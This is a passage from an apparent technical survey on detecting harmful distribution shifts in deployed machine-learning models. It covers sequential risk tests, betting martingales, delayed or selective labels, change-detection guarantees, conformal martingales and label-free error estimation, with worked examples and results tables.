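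For CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, they monitored a model that outputs a set of labels. The loss was 1 if the set omitted the correct label and 0 otherwise. They used 1,000 clean images to tune the size of the sets so that, with a probability of at least 95%, at most 10% of the sets would miss the correct label. They used another 1,000 images to compute the source bound. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the heaviest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. When they tuned the sets to miss at most 5% of correct labels, the sets grew and fog did less harm, though the heaviest level still consistently led to an alarm. Fog also made the sets larger, which this loss doesn't count as harm. An operator who needs small sets would have to include their size in the loss.

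These were small classifiers with artificial corruptions, and every label was available at once. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests the same hypothesis about the running risk, with the aim of detecting harmful shifts sooner.

### Labels that arrive late or in batches

The test needs no correction when an operator processes labels in batches. The guarantee for L covers every time at once, so updating L only after every 50 labels keeps the false alarm rate within its limit, though it may delay the alarm by up to one batch.

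A delay that is the same for every case also doesn't raise the false alarm rate, but the test can't detect anything until the labels arrive. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the blind period. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated it for a model that predicts whether patients will seek mental health treatment. The detector, which wasn't a sequential test, responded when precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) fell by more than 5% from its baseline. It responded shortly after the decline began when labels were immediate, several steps later when they were delayed by a week, and never when they were delayed by a month or a year. However, the simulation covered only about 34 days, so a month's delay left almost no labels to work with.

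Delays are more dangerous when they depend on the outcome. In card fraud, Solozobov explains, customers report unauthorised charges after days or weeks, and the bank can assume that the other transactions were genuine only after customers have had time to report them. If the test counts each case when its label arrives, missed frauds enter before the genuine transactions of the same day, and the error rate looks too high. The operator can avoid this by waiting until the reporting period for a day's transactions has ended, then adding them to the test all at once.

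Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, use the model's own probabilities in place of missing labels. Until a label arrives, they count a case with a 90% predicted probability of fraud as 0.9 of a fraud. The bias of this estimate depends on calibration, which is how closely the probabilities match actual frequencies, and a harmful shift can destroy that match. In their experiments, the correction recovered recall (the share of true positives found) in some real settings, but only partly corrected precision.

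### Labels for only some of the cases

Labels are often too expensive to obtain for every case. If the operator chooses which cases to label at random, regardless of their inputs and outputs, the labelled cases are a representative sample, and the test can run on them alone. However, the test takes longer. If it needs 184 labels and the operator labels 1% of cases, it needs about 18,400 cases.

An operator can shorten the wait for an alarm by labelling more cases once errors start to appear. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, studies such rules for a fixed ceiling. The bettor's wealth changes only when a label comes in, and the false alarm guarantee still holds if the decision to request a label depends only on the past. But a rule that relies only on earlier labels gets no new information between requests. Cao proves that, for strict false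 alarm limits and low label rates, this adds a worst-case wait of about 1/b cases, where b is the share labelled in normal operation. At 1%, that is about 100 cases.

Changes in the inputs can trigger labelling sooner, but Cao's alarms still depend only on the labels. In a test on US census data, an income-prediction model had an error rate of 17.1% in California. The inputs from Washington, DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, yet the error rate was 14.9% in DC and 27.8% in South Dakota. However, a benign shift can trigger requests for nearly every label.

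### When the labelled cases mislead

The test breaks down if the chance of getting a label depends on whether the output was right. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this problem to 1983 medical research on verification bias, which arises when only selected patients receive the definitive test for a disease.

Complaints are an everyday example. Suppose a model is wrong in 3% of cases, and users complain about 30% of wrong outputs and 1% of right ones. If the operator labels only the cases with complaints, about 48% of the labelled outputs are wrong. A test that compares this rate with the source risk raises a false alarm almost at once, and more data collected this way only strengthen the false evidence of harm.

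Comparing complaints with earlier complaints doesn't solve the problem. If users start to report 60% of wrong outputs, the share of errors among complaints rises to 65%, even though the model hasn't changed. If the error rate doubles to 6% but errors of every kind become harder to notice, so that users report only 10% of them, the share falls to 39%.

Bias also arises if the chance of a label depends only on the input. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a model with 75% accuracy. Its accuracy on labelled cases was 63% when hard cases were more likely to have labels and 85% when easy cases were. Weighting each labelled case by one over its probability of having a label brought the estimate back to 75%.

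A model can cause such a bias itself. Corbin and colleagues trained three models on hospital records to predict the results of blood tests, then simulated an alert that discourages doctors from ordering tests with predictable results. If doctors follow the advice, those cases never get a label. On the remaining cases, the models appeared up to 20% worse at ranking patients by risk than they really were, so a hospital might have withdrawn a useful tool.

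The weights work only if the probabilities are right. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) warns that it may be impossible to estimate them accurately in a hospital, because it is hard to anticipate how doctors' trust in an algorithm will change. Corbin and colleagues avoid estimating them by using a system that withholds each alert at random with a known probability. If that probability is 5%, each case with a withheld alert gets a weight of 20.

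The same approach works for complaints. After the complaint period ends, the operator labels every case that drew a complaint and a random 5% of the others, giving them weights of 1 and 20 respectively. The weighted losses then have the right average, however users behave. Howard and colleagues give a confidence sequence for such weighted averages in randomised experiments, provided the probabilities are known and bounded away from zero. Large weights increase the variance. In the example with a 3% error rate, the operator needs about fifteen times as many cases as with full labelling to reach the same precision, but about the same number of labels.

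## Which risk does an alarm concern, and how late does it come?

A model's risk can rise sharply while its running risk, the average since deployment, barely moves. A long period of low risk therefore delays an alarm based on the running risk. Other tests check whether the risk has exceeded the limit at any single step. These can react sooner, but only if the earlier period of low risk no longer counts as evidence against harm, and excluding that evidence affects how many false alarms the operator has to accept.

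### The cost of averaging

Suppose the limit is 5%, and a model has a risk of 2% for its first 10,000 observations. Then the risk jumps to 10%. After n further observations,

running risk = (0.02 × 10,000 + 0.10 × n) / (10,000 + n),

which passes 5% only when n exceeds 6,000. By then, the model has made about 600 errors since the jump, compared with 120 at the old risk. Statistical uncertainty plays no part in this delay, and an operator who knew every risk exactly would have to wait just as long. A real test takes longer because its lower bound also has to pass the limit. If the bound lies three standard errors below the average, the alarm comes after about 7,800 observations.

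The wait is proportional to the length of the clean period:

wait = clean period × (limit − old risk) / (new risk − limit).

After 100,000 clean observations, the delay would be 60,000. A temporary fault may never trigger an alarm. If someone repairs the model 5,000 observations after the jump, the running risk peaks at 4.7%, and the null hypothesis remains true despite about 500 errors. The same delay affects newer monitors of the running risk, such as those in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*.

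Direct bets instead test the narrower null hypothesis that the expected loss, given the past, stays within the limit at every step. In the example, this hypothesis becomes false at observation 10,001.

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) draws the same distinction for tests of whether one forecaster is better than another. Its strong null hypothesis is that at every step the first forecaster is no better than the second, and its weak one is that the first is no better on average. A powerful test will reject the strong hypothesis if the first forecaster is sometimes better, even if the second is better in general, and a reader could easily misunderstand that result. Similarly, a model with a risk of 8% for one hour each night and 1% the rest of the time has an average risk of about 1.3%, so an alarm triggered by that hour would mislead an operator who cares only about the daily average.

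### Betting against every step

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the step-by-step hypothesis by betting directly against a fixed limit. As before, the test raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted false alarm rate. The true label must arrive after each decision, but the observations needn't be independent, and the distribution may shift in any way.

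Timans and colleagues show that an alarm is certain to come eventually if the risk exceeds the limit at all but finitely many steps. This result covers only part of the alternative hypothesis, which is true if the risk exceeds the limit even once. No test can reliably detect a violation that lasts for one observation.

A clean period can slow this test too. For example, a fixed bet of λ = 1.05 is the best choice for detecting a rise to 10% when the limit is 5%. With this bet, each error doubles wealth, and each correct output multiplies it by about 0.947. While the risk is 2%, typical wealth shrinks by 3.8% per observation, and after 10,000 observations it is around 10⁻¹⁷⁰. After the risk jumps to 10%, wealth grows by 2.1% per observation. The bettor needs about 18,900 observations to win back the lost wealth and another 145 to reach 20, the alarm threshold for α = 5%. The total is about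 three times as long as the running risk takes to cross the limit.

Timans and colleagues derive a worst-case delay for a change at time T. They approximate the logarithm of wealth by λ times the sum of (loss − limit), which is reasonable for small bets. On average, this sum falls before the change and rises afterwards, so the expected delay is about

log(1/α) / (λ × excess) + T × (limit − old risk) / excess,

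where the excess is the new risk minus the limit. The second term is again 6,000 in the example. Their summary formula divides T by λ as well, but in the derivation λ cancels out of this term, so betting more can't shorten that part of the wait. For larger bets, the approximation is too optimistic, as the fixed bet of 1.05 shows.

In the experiments, the bettor avoids losing wealth by setting λ from the estimated excess over the limit, as in the simple rule of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. If the average past loss is at or below the limit, λ is zero and wealth does not change. But if the bettor averages over the whole history, betting resumes only when that average passes 5%, about 6,000 observations after the jump.

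A sliding window solves this problem. If the bettor averages only the last 200 losses, the average typically passes 5% about 75 observations after the jump. Using a window to choose λ doesn't affect the false alarm guarantee, because λ still depends only on the past. Recalculating wealth over a moving window would break the guarantee, since each window is effectively a new test. Timans and colleagues warn that short windows make a monitor more sensitive to misleading recent data and can raise the chance of false alarms.

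### What the experiments found

Timans and colleagues tried the test on three kinds of data, with the limit and the permitted false alarm rate both at 10%. They ran each experiment 50 times:

- **Outliers.** A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had to flag pictures of house numbers as outliers. The share of house numbers rose by 5 percentage points every 200 steps.
- **Satellite images.** A classifier trained on images from 2002 to 2012 output sets of possible land uses for images from 2013 to 2017. The loss was 1 if the set omitted the correct label.
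- **Ship's turbine.** A model trained on a healthy gas turbine predicted an interval for its compressor's condition as it slowly wore out. The loss was 1 if the interval missed the true value.

Each model turned its scores into decisions with an adjustable threshold, and the test monitored about a hundred candidate thresholds at once. The false alarm guarantee covers each threshold separately, so it doesn't limit the chance of a false alarm for at least one of them.

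The table gives average delays in steps, with one observation per step. The raw average is a simple monitor that raises an alarm once the average loss exceeds the limit.

| Data | Betting, full history | Betting, last 50 steps | Raw average, full history | Raw average, last 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 563 | 349 | 408 | 77 |
| Satellite images | 262 | 239 | 166 | 101 |
| Ship's turbine | 1,416 | 394 | 1,373 | 146 |

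The betting test raised no false alarms in any of these settings. The raw average was faster, but with the 50-step window its false alarm rate exceeded 10% for 71% of thresholds in the outlier experiment, 6% of thresholds in the satellite experiment and 9% in the turbine experiment. These results don't apply to the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which controls its false alarm rate by comparing a confidence bound with the limit.

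The window helped most with the turbine, which started with a long healthy period. With the full history, the betting test was only 43 steps slower than the raw average on the turbine, as one would expect if the test began to bet heavily only when the average passed the limit.

Larger batches also shortened the delay but required more labels. In the outlier experiment, with 50 observations per step and a 50-step window, the average delay fell from 349 steps to 131, while the number of labels used during the delay rose from 349 to about 6,550.

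### Starting again

A monitor can also discard the clean period. In *Deciding When to Decide* (2026), a monitor checks at equally spaced review times whether a decision already in use is still close enough to the best one, using only a window of the most recent observations. When the change is abrupt, the paper measures the delay from the first review whose window contains only data from after the change. With a window of 500 observations and a review every 100, that review comes no more than about 600 observations after the change, however long the clean period was. But the operator must choose the window size. A short window may not contain enough data to reveal a small rise, while a long one reacts slowly to a large rise. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo point out in *E-detectors* (2022) that the best size depends on how much the distribution changes, which nobody knows beforehand.

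The operator can also restart the test on a schedule. If the operator resets wealth to 1 every 1,000 observations, the bettor never has more than 1,000 clean observations to overcome. However, the guarantee allows another 5% chance of a false alarm with every restart, or an average of one false alarm per 20 restarts.

In 1971, Gary Lorden took this idea to its limit by starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm as soon as any of them does. One of these tests starts exactly when the change happens, so data from before the change can't delay it. With so many tests, a false alarm will usually come eventually, but Lorden proved that if each test has a false alarm rate of α, the average run length is at least 1/α. The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*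 (2023) extends the scheme to confidence sequences, starting a new one at each step, and obtains the same bound.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to convert their own test in this way. Besides the running risk since deployment, the converted test checks the average risk from every other possible starting point. Some of these averages cover a single step, so they all stay within the limit only if the risk does so at every step.

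E-detectors combine all these tests into one number. Shin and colleagues define an e-detector as a non-negative process whose expected value at any stopping time, if no change has occurred, is at most the expected number of observations by that time. For an e-process, the limit is 1.

One way to build an e-detector is to let a new bettor enter the game with a wealth of 1 before every observation. The e-detector is their total wealth. After n observations, the bettors have brought in n units between them, and none can expect a profit under the null hypothesis, so their expected total is at most n. If they all bet in the same way, the monitor needs to store only one number, which it updates by

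new total = (old total + 1) × multiplier for the latest loss.

The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 1/α, so the expected total at the alarm is at least 1/α. That expected total is also at most the expected number of observations up to the alarm, which is the average run length. The average run length is therefore at least 1/α.

This procedure is a version of the Shiryaev–Roberts method from classical change detection. The related and better-known CUSUM method monitors the richest bettor's wealth instead of the total. Shin and colleagues recommend the total if both methods use the threshold 1/α, because the total is never smaller than the richest bettor's wealth and so never raises the alarm later.

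They demonstrated an e-detector on the Cleveland Cavaliers' point margins in basketball games from 2010 to 2018. The null hypothesis was an average margin of at most −1, and they wanted to detect a rise above +1. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points. They set the average run length, which is the expected number of games before a false alarm, to at least 1,000, or more than ten regular seasons. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

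### A lifetime guarantee or an average between alarms

An average run length is a weaker guarantee than a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that the reciprocal of the average run length can be read as the rate of false alarms if the detector restarts after each one. At a million interactions a day, an average run length of 1,000 allows up to about 1,000 false alarms a day. The actual number depends on the model's risk. With the bets in the example, a model with a risk of exactly 5% would cause a false alarm every 1,000 to 2,000 observations on average, or 500 to 1,000 a day. A model with a risk of 2% would cause far fewer.

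The average also reveals little about any single run. A detector that has a 50% chance of raising an alarm at the first observation, and otherwise never raises one, has an infinite average run length.

Shin and colleagues show how to obtain a lifetime guarantee from the same construction. The bettors start with smaller amounts that add up to at most 1, such as 1/(j(j + 1)) for bettor number j, so the total is an ordinary e-process. But later bettors start with less money, so they take longer to reach the alarm threshold. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) compares the two guarantees for a related method. The delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length under a guarantee on that length, and with log(t/α) under a lifetime guarantee, where t is the time of the change. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also notes that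 limiting the probability of a false alarm often leads to longer delays.

The following table applies both guarantees to the jump from 2% to 10%. The delays use the growth-rate approximation for the bettor who enters at the jump, with the best λ. Other bettors' wealth can only make the alarm earlier.

| Guarantee | Delay after 10,000 clean observations | Delay after 1 million clean observations |
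|---|---|---|
| Average run length of 1,000 | 330 | 330 |
| Average run length of 1 million | 670 | 670 |
| Average run length of 1 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lifetime false alarm rate of 5% | 1,040 | 1,480 |
| Running risk, known exactly | 6,000 | 600,000 |

If an alarm shuts down a service that many people depend on, the operator should normally choose the lifetime guarantee. If an alarm only asks an engineer to look at some recent outputs, an average run length is enough, and the operator can set it by how many unnecessary reviews the team can handle. At a million labelled observations a day, one unnecessary review a week corresponds to an average run length of seven million observations. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) studies a similar situation, in which many false alarms precede a change in the distant future, and proves exact optimality results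 for the Shiryaev–Roberts method when the distributions before and after the change are known.

*A Note on Online Change Point Detection* describes a compromise between the two, a variant that limits the probability of a false alarm within any period of a chosen length, such as a month.

The choice matters more when labels are scarce, because run lengths and delays count only the observations that the test uses. With a million labels a day, collecting 1,480 observations instead of 330 takes less than two extra minutes. With 100 labels a day, it takes about fifteen days instead of three. At that rate, an average run length of 1,000 would allow a false alarm every ten days.

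### What silence means

The absence of an alarm is evidence of safety only if the test would probably have raised one had the risk been too high. The false alarm rate doesn't show whether it would have, because even a test that never raises an alarm has a false alarm rate of zero.

A working test can also be unlikely to detect some harmful shifts. If the risk has been 6% from the start, above the limit of 5%, the wealth of the single bettor with a λ of 1.05 still tends to shrink, and the probability of an alarm is at most about 21% however long the test runs. A million observations without an alarm would therefore provide little evidence about whether the risk is 5% or 6%. Bets that adapt to the data would eventually detect the rise, but small rises remain slow to detect. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) shows that a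 detector can find any fixed rise in the mean with a delay that grows only with the logarithm of the average run length, but the constants in this result get worse as the new mean approaches the limit. With an average run length of one million, a bettor who uses the best λ for each case needs about 670 observations to detect a rise to 10% and about 14,000 to detect a rise to 6%.

Before taking the absence of an alarm as reassurance, an operator needs to know the test's power in a specific case. For instance, the test might have a 95% chance of raising an alarm within 500 observations if the risk jumps to 10%. The operator also needs to know when that jump is assumed to occur, because the same test may detect a jump quickly in the first week but very slowly after a year.

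To get direct evidence of safety, an operator can reverse the hypotheses. Timans and colleagues describe this for a stream whose distribution never changes. The null hypothesis becomes that the risk exceeds the limit, and the bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ(limit − z), so it grows when losses are below the limit. If the true risk is 2% and the limit is 5%, a bettor with the best λ would need about 250 observations to establish at the 5% significance level that the risk is within the limit. That conclusion would hold for future observations only as long as the distribution stays the same.

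## Can a test for any change be made to respond only to harm?

A test of risk needs a chosen loss and true labels. A more general test raises an alarm at any change in the stream, and several researchers have tried to keep such tests from responding to harmless changes. The main sequential version is the conformal test martingale, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) dates the method's first use in change-point detection to 2005. It also explains that the method is appealing because the standard CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts statistics require strong assumptions about the distributions before and after the change, which are usually unknown in practice. Research on the method continues, for example in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026).

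### Betting on ranks

The null hypothesis is exchangeability, which means that every order of the observations is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution satisfy it. The test has four steps:

1. Give each new case a conformity score, which is low if the case looks abnormal. If labels are available, the score can be minus the size of the model's error.
2. Rank the new score among all the scores so far, including itself. The p-value is the share of scores below it, with ties broken at random. If the new score is the third lowest of 100, the p-value lies between 0.02 and 0.03.
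3. Bet on the p-value before seeing it. A bettor who expects low scores can multiply wealth by 1.5 − p, which is 1.475 for a p-value of 0.025 and 0.6 for a p-value of 0.9.
4. Raise an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α.

Under exchangeability, the newest case is equally likely to hold any rank, so the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the data. The average multiplier is therefore 1, and Ville's inequality limits the false alarm rate to α. The bettor here compares each case only with earlier cases, rather than betting against a fixed limit on the loss as in the tests of risk.

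### When to retrain

In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) used these martingales to decide when a model needs retraining. They trained models to predict the quality ratings of white wines. They then ran each martingale on about 1,100 white wines that its model had not trained on, followed by red wines, for which the predictions were much worse. The score was the true rating minus the predicted one. With a random forest, one of the models, wealth began to rise sharply soon after the switch to red wines and reached about 10⁷⁰. When the stream stayed with white wines, wealth fell.

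Vovk and colleagues use three martingales, each based on a model trained on a different two thirds of the training data. The operator retrains when two of the three reach 100. Each has at most a 1% chance of falsely reaching 100, so the expected number of false crossings is at most 0.03, and the probability of two or more is at most 1.5%. A martingale's wealth shrinks during a long clean period, to a median of 10⁻¹⁷²⁰ after a million simulated cases. They therefore added a second trigger for later changes, based on CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts.

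They also compared scores by how many red wines each needed for an alarm at a threshold of 100:

| Score | Model | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| True rating minus prediction | Neural network | 55 |
| True rating minus prediction | Support vector regression | 156 |
| Absolute error | Neural network | 88 |
| Absolute error | Support vector regression | 720 |
| Distance to the nearest training wine | None | 29 |

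The fastest score uses neither ratings nor predictions, so a quick alarm is only weak evidence of harm. Scores based on errors are more selective. Vovk and colleagues point out that such a score won't reveal a moderate covariate shift if the model still performs well under it, which is reasonable because the model doesn't need retraining.

### Five simulations

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested whether a score built from errors is enough to separate harmful shifts from benign ones. They used the Gaussian simulation described earlier, where the source risk is 12.7%. A correct prediction scored 1, and an error scored the probability the model gave the true label. The bettor bet only on low p-values, so better predictions couldn't increase wealth. They ran each simulation 50 times. The risks in the table follow from the formula given earlier.

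| Simulation | Share of class 1 | Risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful from the start | 75% throughout | 26% | Missed |
| Harmful after 100 clean points | 25%, then 75% | 12.7%, then 26% | Detected in a small fraction of runs |
| Slow benign drift | 10% to 45%, rising 5 points every 75 cases | 8.7% to 18.0% | No consistent detection |
| Slow harmful drift | 50% to 85%, rising 5 points every 75 cases | 19.3% to 28.6% | No consistent detection |
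| Sharp harmful drift | 10% to 90%, rising 20 points every 150 cases | 8.7% to 30.0% | Consistently detected |

The test misses the first shift because nothing changes during the stream. If 26% of the cases so far were errors, a new error gets a p-value in the lowest 26% of the range. With a constant error rate, such p-values occur 26% of the time, as expected under the null hypothesis. The model makes errors twice as often as it did on the source, but the test has no source data to compare it with.

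A hundred clean points help only a little, because the shifted cases soon outnumber them in the ranking. After 900 shifted cases, about 24.7% of all cases so far are errors, so an error rate of 26% hardly looks unusual. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe this as the shifted distribution becoming the "new normal". The growth-rate approximation used earlier implies that even a bettor who knew both error rates and bet only on whether each case was an error would typically multiply wealth by about 200 in total, however long the stream ran. A real bettor has to learn the rates and so gains less.

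The two slow drifts look alike because the risk rises by 9.3 points in both, but they are very different when measured against the source. The running risk ends at about 13.4% in the benign drift and 24.0% in the harmful one. If anything, the benign drift provides more evidence of change, because its error rate doubles from a low starting point.

An operator can avoid the first failure by running the martingale through source data before deployment, as Vovk and colleagues did. With 1,000 clean data points, the same approximation gives a typical final wealth of about 10²³ for a rise from 12.7% to 26%. But the test still has no fixed tolerance, because the smallest rise it can detect depends on the amount of clean data. For a rise of one percentage point, the typical final wealth is about 1.5 with 1,000 clean data points and more than 10¹⁸ with 100,000. The operator therefore can't conclude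 from an alarm that risk has risen by a stated amount.

### Testing for worse outliers

*Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2022) changes the null hypothesis to "the new sample is not substantively worse than the reference sample". Each case has an outlier score, which is higher for stranger cases. The test compares the two samples' contamination rates, meaning the share of each sample that scores above a given threshold. It does this at many thresholds and gives less weight to those in the range where ordinary cases fall. A new sample with fewer outliers than the reference gives no reason for an alarm, although a standard two-sample test might detect the difference.

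The user defines "worse" by choosing the score, which can be a proxy for the model's performance, such as its uncertainty. An alarm indicates an excess of outliers by that score, which corresponds to a rise in risk only if the score tracks the loss. For example, if a new scanner adds a border to every image, a score based on distance from the training images could rise for all of them while the diagnoses stay correct. The null hypothesis doesn't include a tolerance in units of risk, so the alarm doesn't show how much the risk has risen.

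Kamulete's test is also designed to run once, on a complete sample, so an operator who repeats it every week must correct for repeated testing. *Dataset Shift with Outlier Scores*, the documentation for the accompanying software, states that the reference scores must not come from the cases used to fit the scoring model. Those cases would look too ordinary, making the comparison invalid.

### Adapting to the inputs

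In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) designed a martingale that adapts to mild covariate shifts and raises an alarm when adaptation fails. It needs a label for each case. The model it monitors outputs prediction intervals or sets of labels, which should contain the true value at a chosen rate, called coverage, such as 90%.

The method corrects the ranking for the change in inputs. Suppose half of the source patients are young and half are old, and the model makes larger errors on the old. If 90% of the target patients are young, the target errors will look unusually small compared with the source errors. The method gives each young source patient a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each old one a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed, the p-values from the weighted ranking are evenly spread again.

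In practice, nobody knows these weights. A second martingale monitors only the inputs, and when its wealth passes a threshold, the system starts training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The system estimates the weights from the classifier's probabilities and also uses these weights to adjust its prediction intervals. From then on, the source side of the ranking stays fixed, so shifted cases can't become part of the baseline. If both martingales reach high values, the likely cause is a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct, but if only the main one does, the cause is probably a concept shift.

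In an experiment on US medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a covariate shift after 500 test cases. The prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. An ordinary conformal martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted one adapted to the shift and did not. On CIFAR-10 images with altered brightness, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm even for the mildest shift. The weighted one raised an alarm only for the strongest, in which 70% of the images were corrupted at the highest of the three levels tested.

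They then compared the method with those of Podkopaev and Ramdas on harmful concept shifts. Both monitored models with prediction intervals, and the tests of risk used a tolerance of zero. The table gives average delays, measured in cases. The first two methods have a lifetime false alarm rate of 1%, and the last two have an average run length of 20,000.

| Data | Weighted martingale | Sequential test of risk | Weighted martingale with Shiryaev–Roberts | Change detector for risk |
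|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

With a lifetime guarantee, the martingale was more than three times as fast as the test of risk. The martingale uses the size of each error, whereas the test of risk uses only whether the true value falls outside the interval. The test of risk also has to allow for uncertainty in the source risk. With an average run length guarantee, the martingale's advantage was small on medical spending and disappeared on bike rentals.

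However, the two methods test different hypotheses. The null hypothesis in *WATCH* is both that the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged and that the estimated weights are correct. This can be true even when the risk has risen. Suppose the model misclassifies 5% of young patients and 25% of old ones, so that its source risk is 15%. If 90% of target patients are old, the risk rises to 23%, but with the correct weights the null hypothesis is still true. The system can keep its coverage by giving larger sets of possible labels, but someone who relies on the single most likely label will see the error rate rise by 8 percentage points. A test of risk with a tolerance of 5 points would treat this shift as harmful.

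The null hypothesis can also be false when the risk has fallen. Prinster and colleagues simulated a shift in which logistic regression couldn't estimate the weights. Coverage rose well above its target, and the martingale raised an alarm. They count such excess coverage as harmful because the intervals are wider than necessary. An operator who cares only about how often the intervals miss the true value would call the alarm false. As with the other change tests, an alarm doesn't measure how much the risk has risen.

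The weighted p-values all reuse the same sample of source cases, so they aren't independent. For the version used in the experiments, the false alarm guarantee also assumes that the scores in this sample have exactly the same distribution as in the whole source, which is true only in the limit of an infinitely large sample.

### The case for testing any change

A test of risk detects only the harm that its loss measures. In the fog experiment described earlier, the loss didn't reflect the growth in the model's sets of labels. A conformal martingale that scores the size of each set could have detected it. A score based on distance from the training data could reveal that a hospital has begun sending images of children to a model assessed only on adults. This would be worth knowing even if the children were too few to affect the average error rate, or if nobody had thought to measure their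 errors separately. Such a score also works before any labels arrive.

A test for any change can detect only changes that affect its score. Solozobov simulated different kinds of drift in about 590,000 transactions and tested a monitor that did not use fraud labels. The monitor detected every covariate drift but missed changes in the relationship between inputs and fraud when the distribution of the inputs stayed the same. Fraudsters can exploit this by making their transactions resemble legitimate ones.

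A sensitive score also responds to harmless patterns in the order of the data, such as the difference between day and night. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding cases to the test in randomly shuffled batches. If each batch covers a full day, shuffling removes the daily cycle but can delay an alarm by up to a day.

Podkopaev and Ramdas object that unnecessary alarms can cause delays and make a model much more expensive to run. The delay and expense depend on what the operator does after an alarm. Retraining a large model is expensive, but operators can often afford to label a few hundred recent cases and use those labels to check whether the risk has risen.

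## Can harm be detected with no labels, by estimating errors?

Sometimes true labels arrive too late to help, or never arrive. A bank, for example, doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan. Several tests therefore replace the true errors with estimates based on the inputs and the model's outputs. These tests need an assumption about the shift, because unlabelled data alone can't distinguish a harmful shift from a benign one that produces the same inputs.

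### Two worlds with the same inputs

Imagine two possible futures in which the model meets exactly the same stream of inputs. In one, its risk stays within the tolerance. In the other, the risk rises above it. The model computes its outputs from the inputs, so the outputs are the same too. A label-free test then has the same data in both futures and raises an alarm with the same probability in both. If α is the permitted false alarm rate,

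power in the harmful future = false alarm probability in the harmless future ≤ α.

With α at 5%, the test detects the harm at most 5% of the time. An operator could do as well by ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random in 5% of deployments. More data or a better error estimator can't raise the 5% limit.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, construct such a pair of futures from two overlapping Gaussian clouds. The same construction works in the Gaussian simulation described earlier, where the source risk is 12.7%. Suppose the right-hand cloud, which is class 1 in the source, grows from 25% of the points to 60%. The points have the same distribution whether this is a label shift or a covariate shift, but the risk differs. In a label shift, all the extra points on the right belong to class 1, and the risk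 rises to 22.0%. In a covariate shift, a point at any given position is as likely to belong to class 1 as before, and the risk rises only to about 16.5%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, harm begins at 17.7%, so only the label shift is harmful.

An operator who knows which kind of shift has occurred can estimate the new risk by reweighting the labelled source cases. For the covariate shift, the weights depend on the inputs, as described earlier. For the label shift, they depend on the class, so each class 1 case gets a weight of 0.60/0.25 = 2.4 and each class 0 case a weight of 0.40/0.75 = 0.53. Each method gives the wrong answer if the other kind of shift has occurred. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that one can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only when the source data, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine the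 probability of each label given the input. Anyone who knew those probabilities could also build the best possible classifier.

The limit is most obvious when the input distribution doesn't change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) notes that any statistic calculated from the inputs then keeps the same distribution, whatever happens to the labels. Cao proves that in this case the inputs can't even help an operator decide when to buy labels, because the minimum delay is the same whether or not a rule monitors them.

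If the two futures are only partly alike, the limit is less severe. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) studies detectors that flag individual outliers and may flag at most 10% of ordinary inputs. Suppose 5% of the stream consists of outliers that look exactly like the most unusual tenth of ordinary inputs. Together, the two groups make up 5% + 9.5% = 14.5% of the stream. The same stream could come from a harmless drift in the ordinary inputs, in which case the detector may flag only 10% of it. The detector therefore can't be guaranteed to catch more than 10/14.5, or 69%, of the outliers.

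Every guarantee for a label-free test depends on an assumption about the shift. This is true whether the test uses an error estimator, the model's confidence, or classifiers trained to disagree with the model.

### Estimating the error rate from confidence

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method, average thresholded confidence. A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the label it predicts. The method uses labelled source data to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of cases below it equals the error rate. In deployment, the estimated error rate is the share of inputs below that threshold. For example, if the model gets 10% of source cases wrong and 10% have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 16% of deployment inputs fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 16%. On a range of image and text datasets, these estimates were two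 to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

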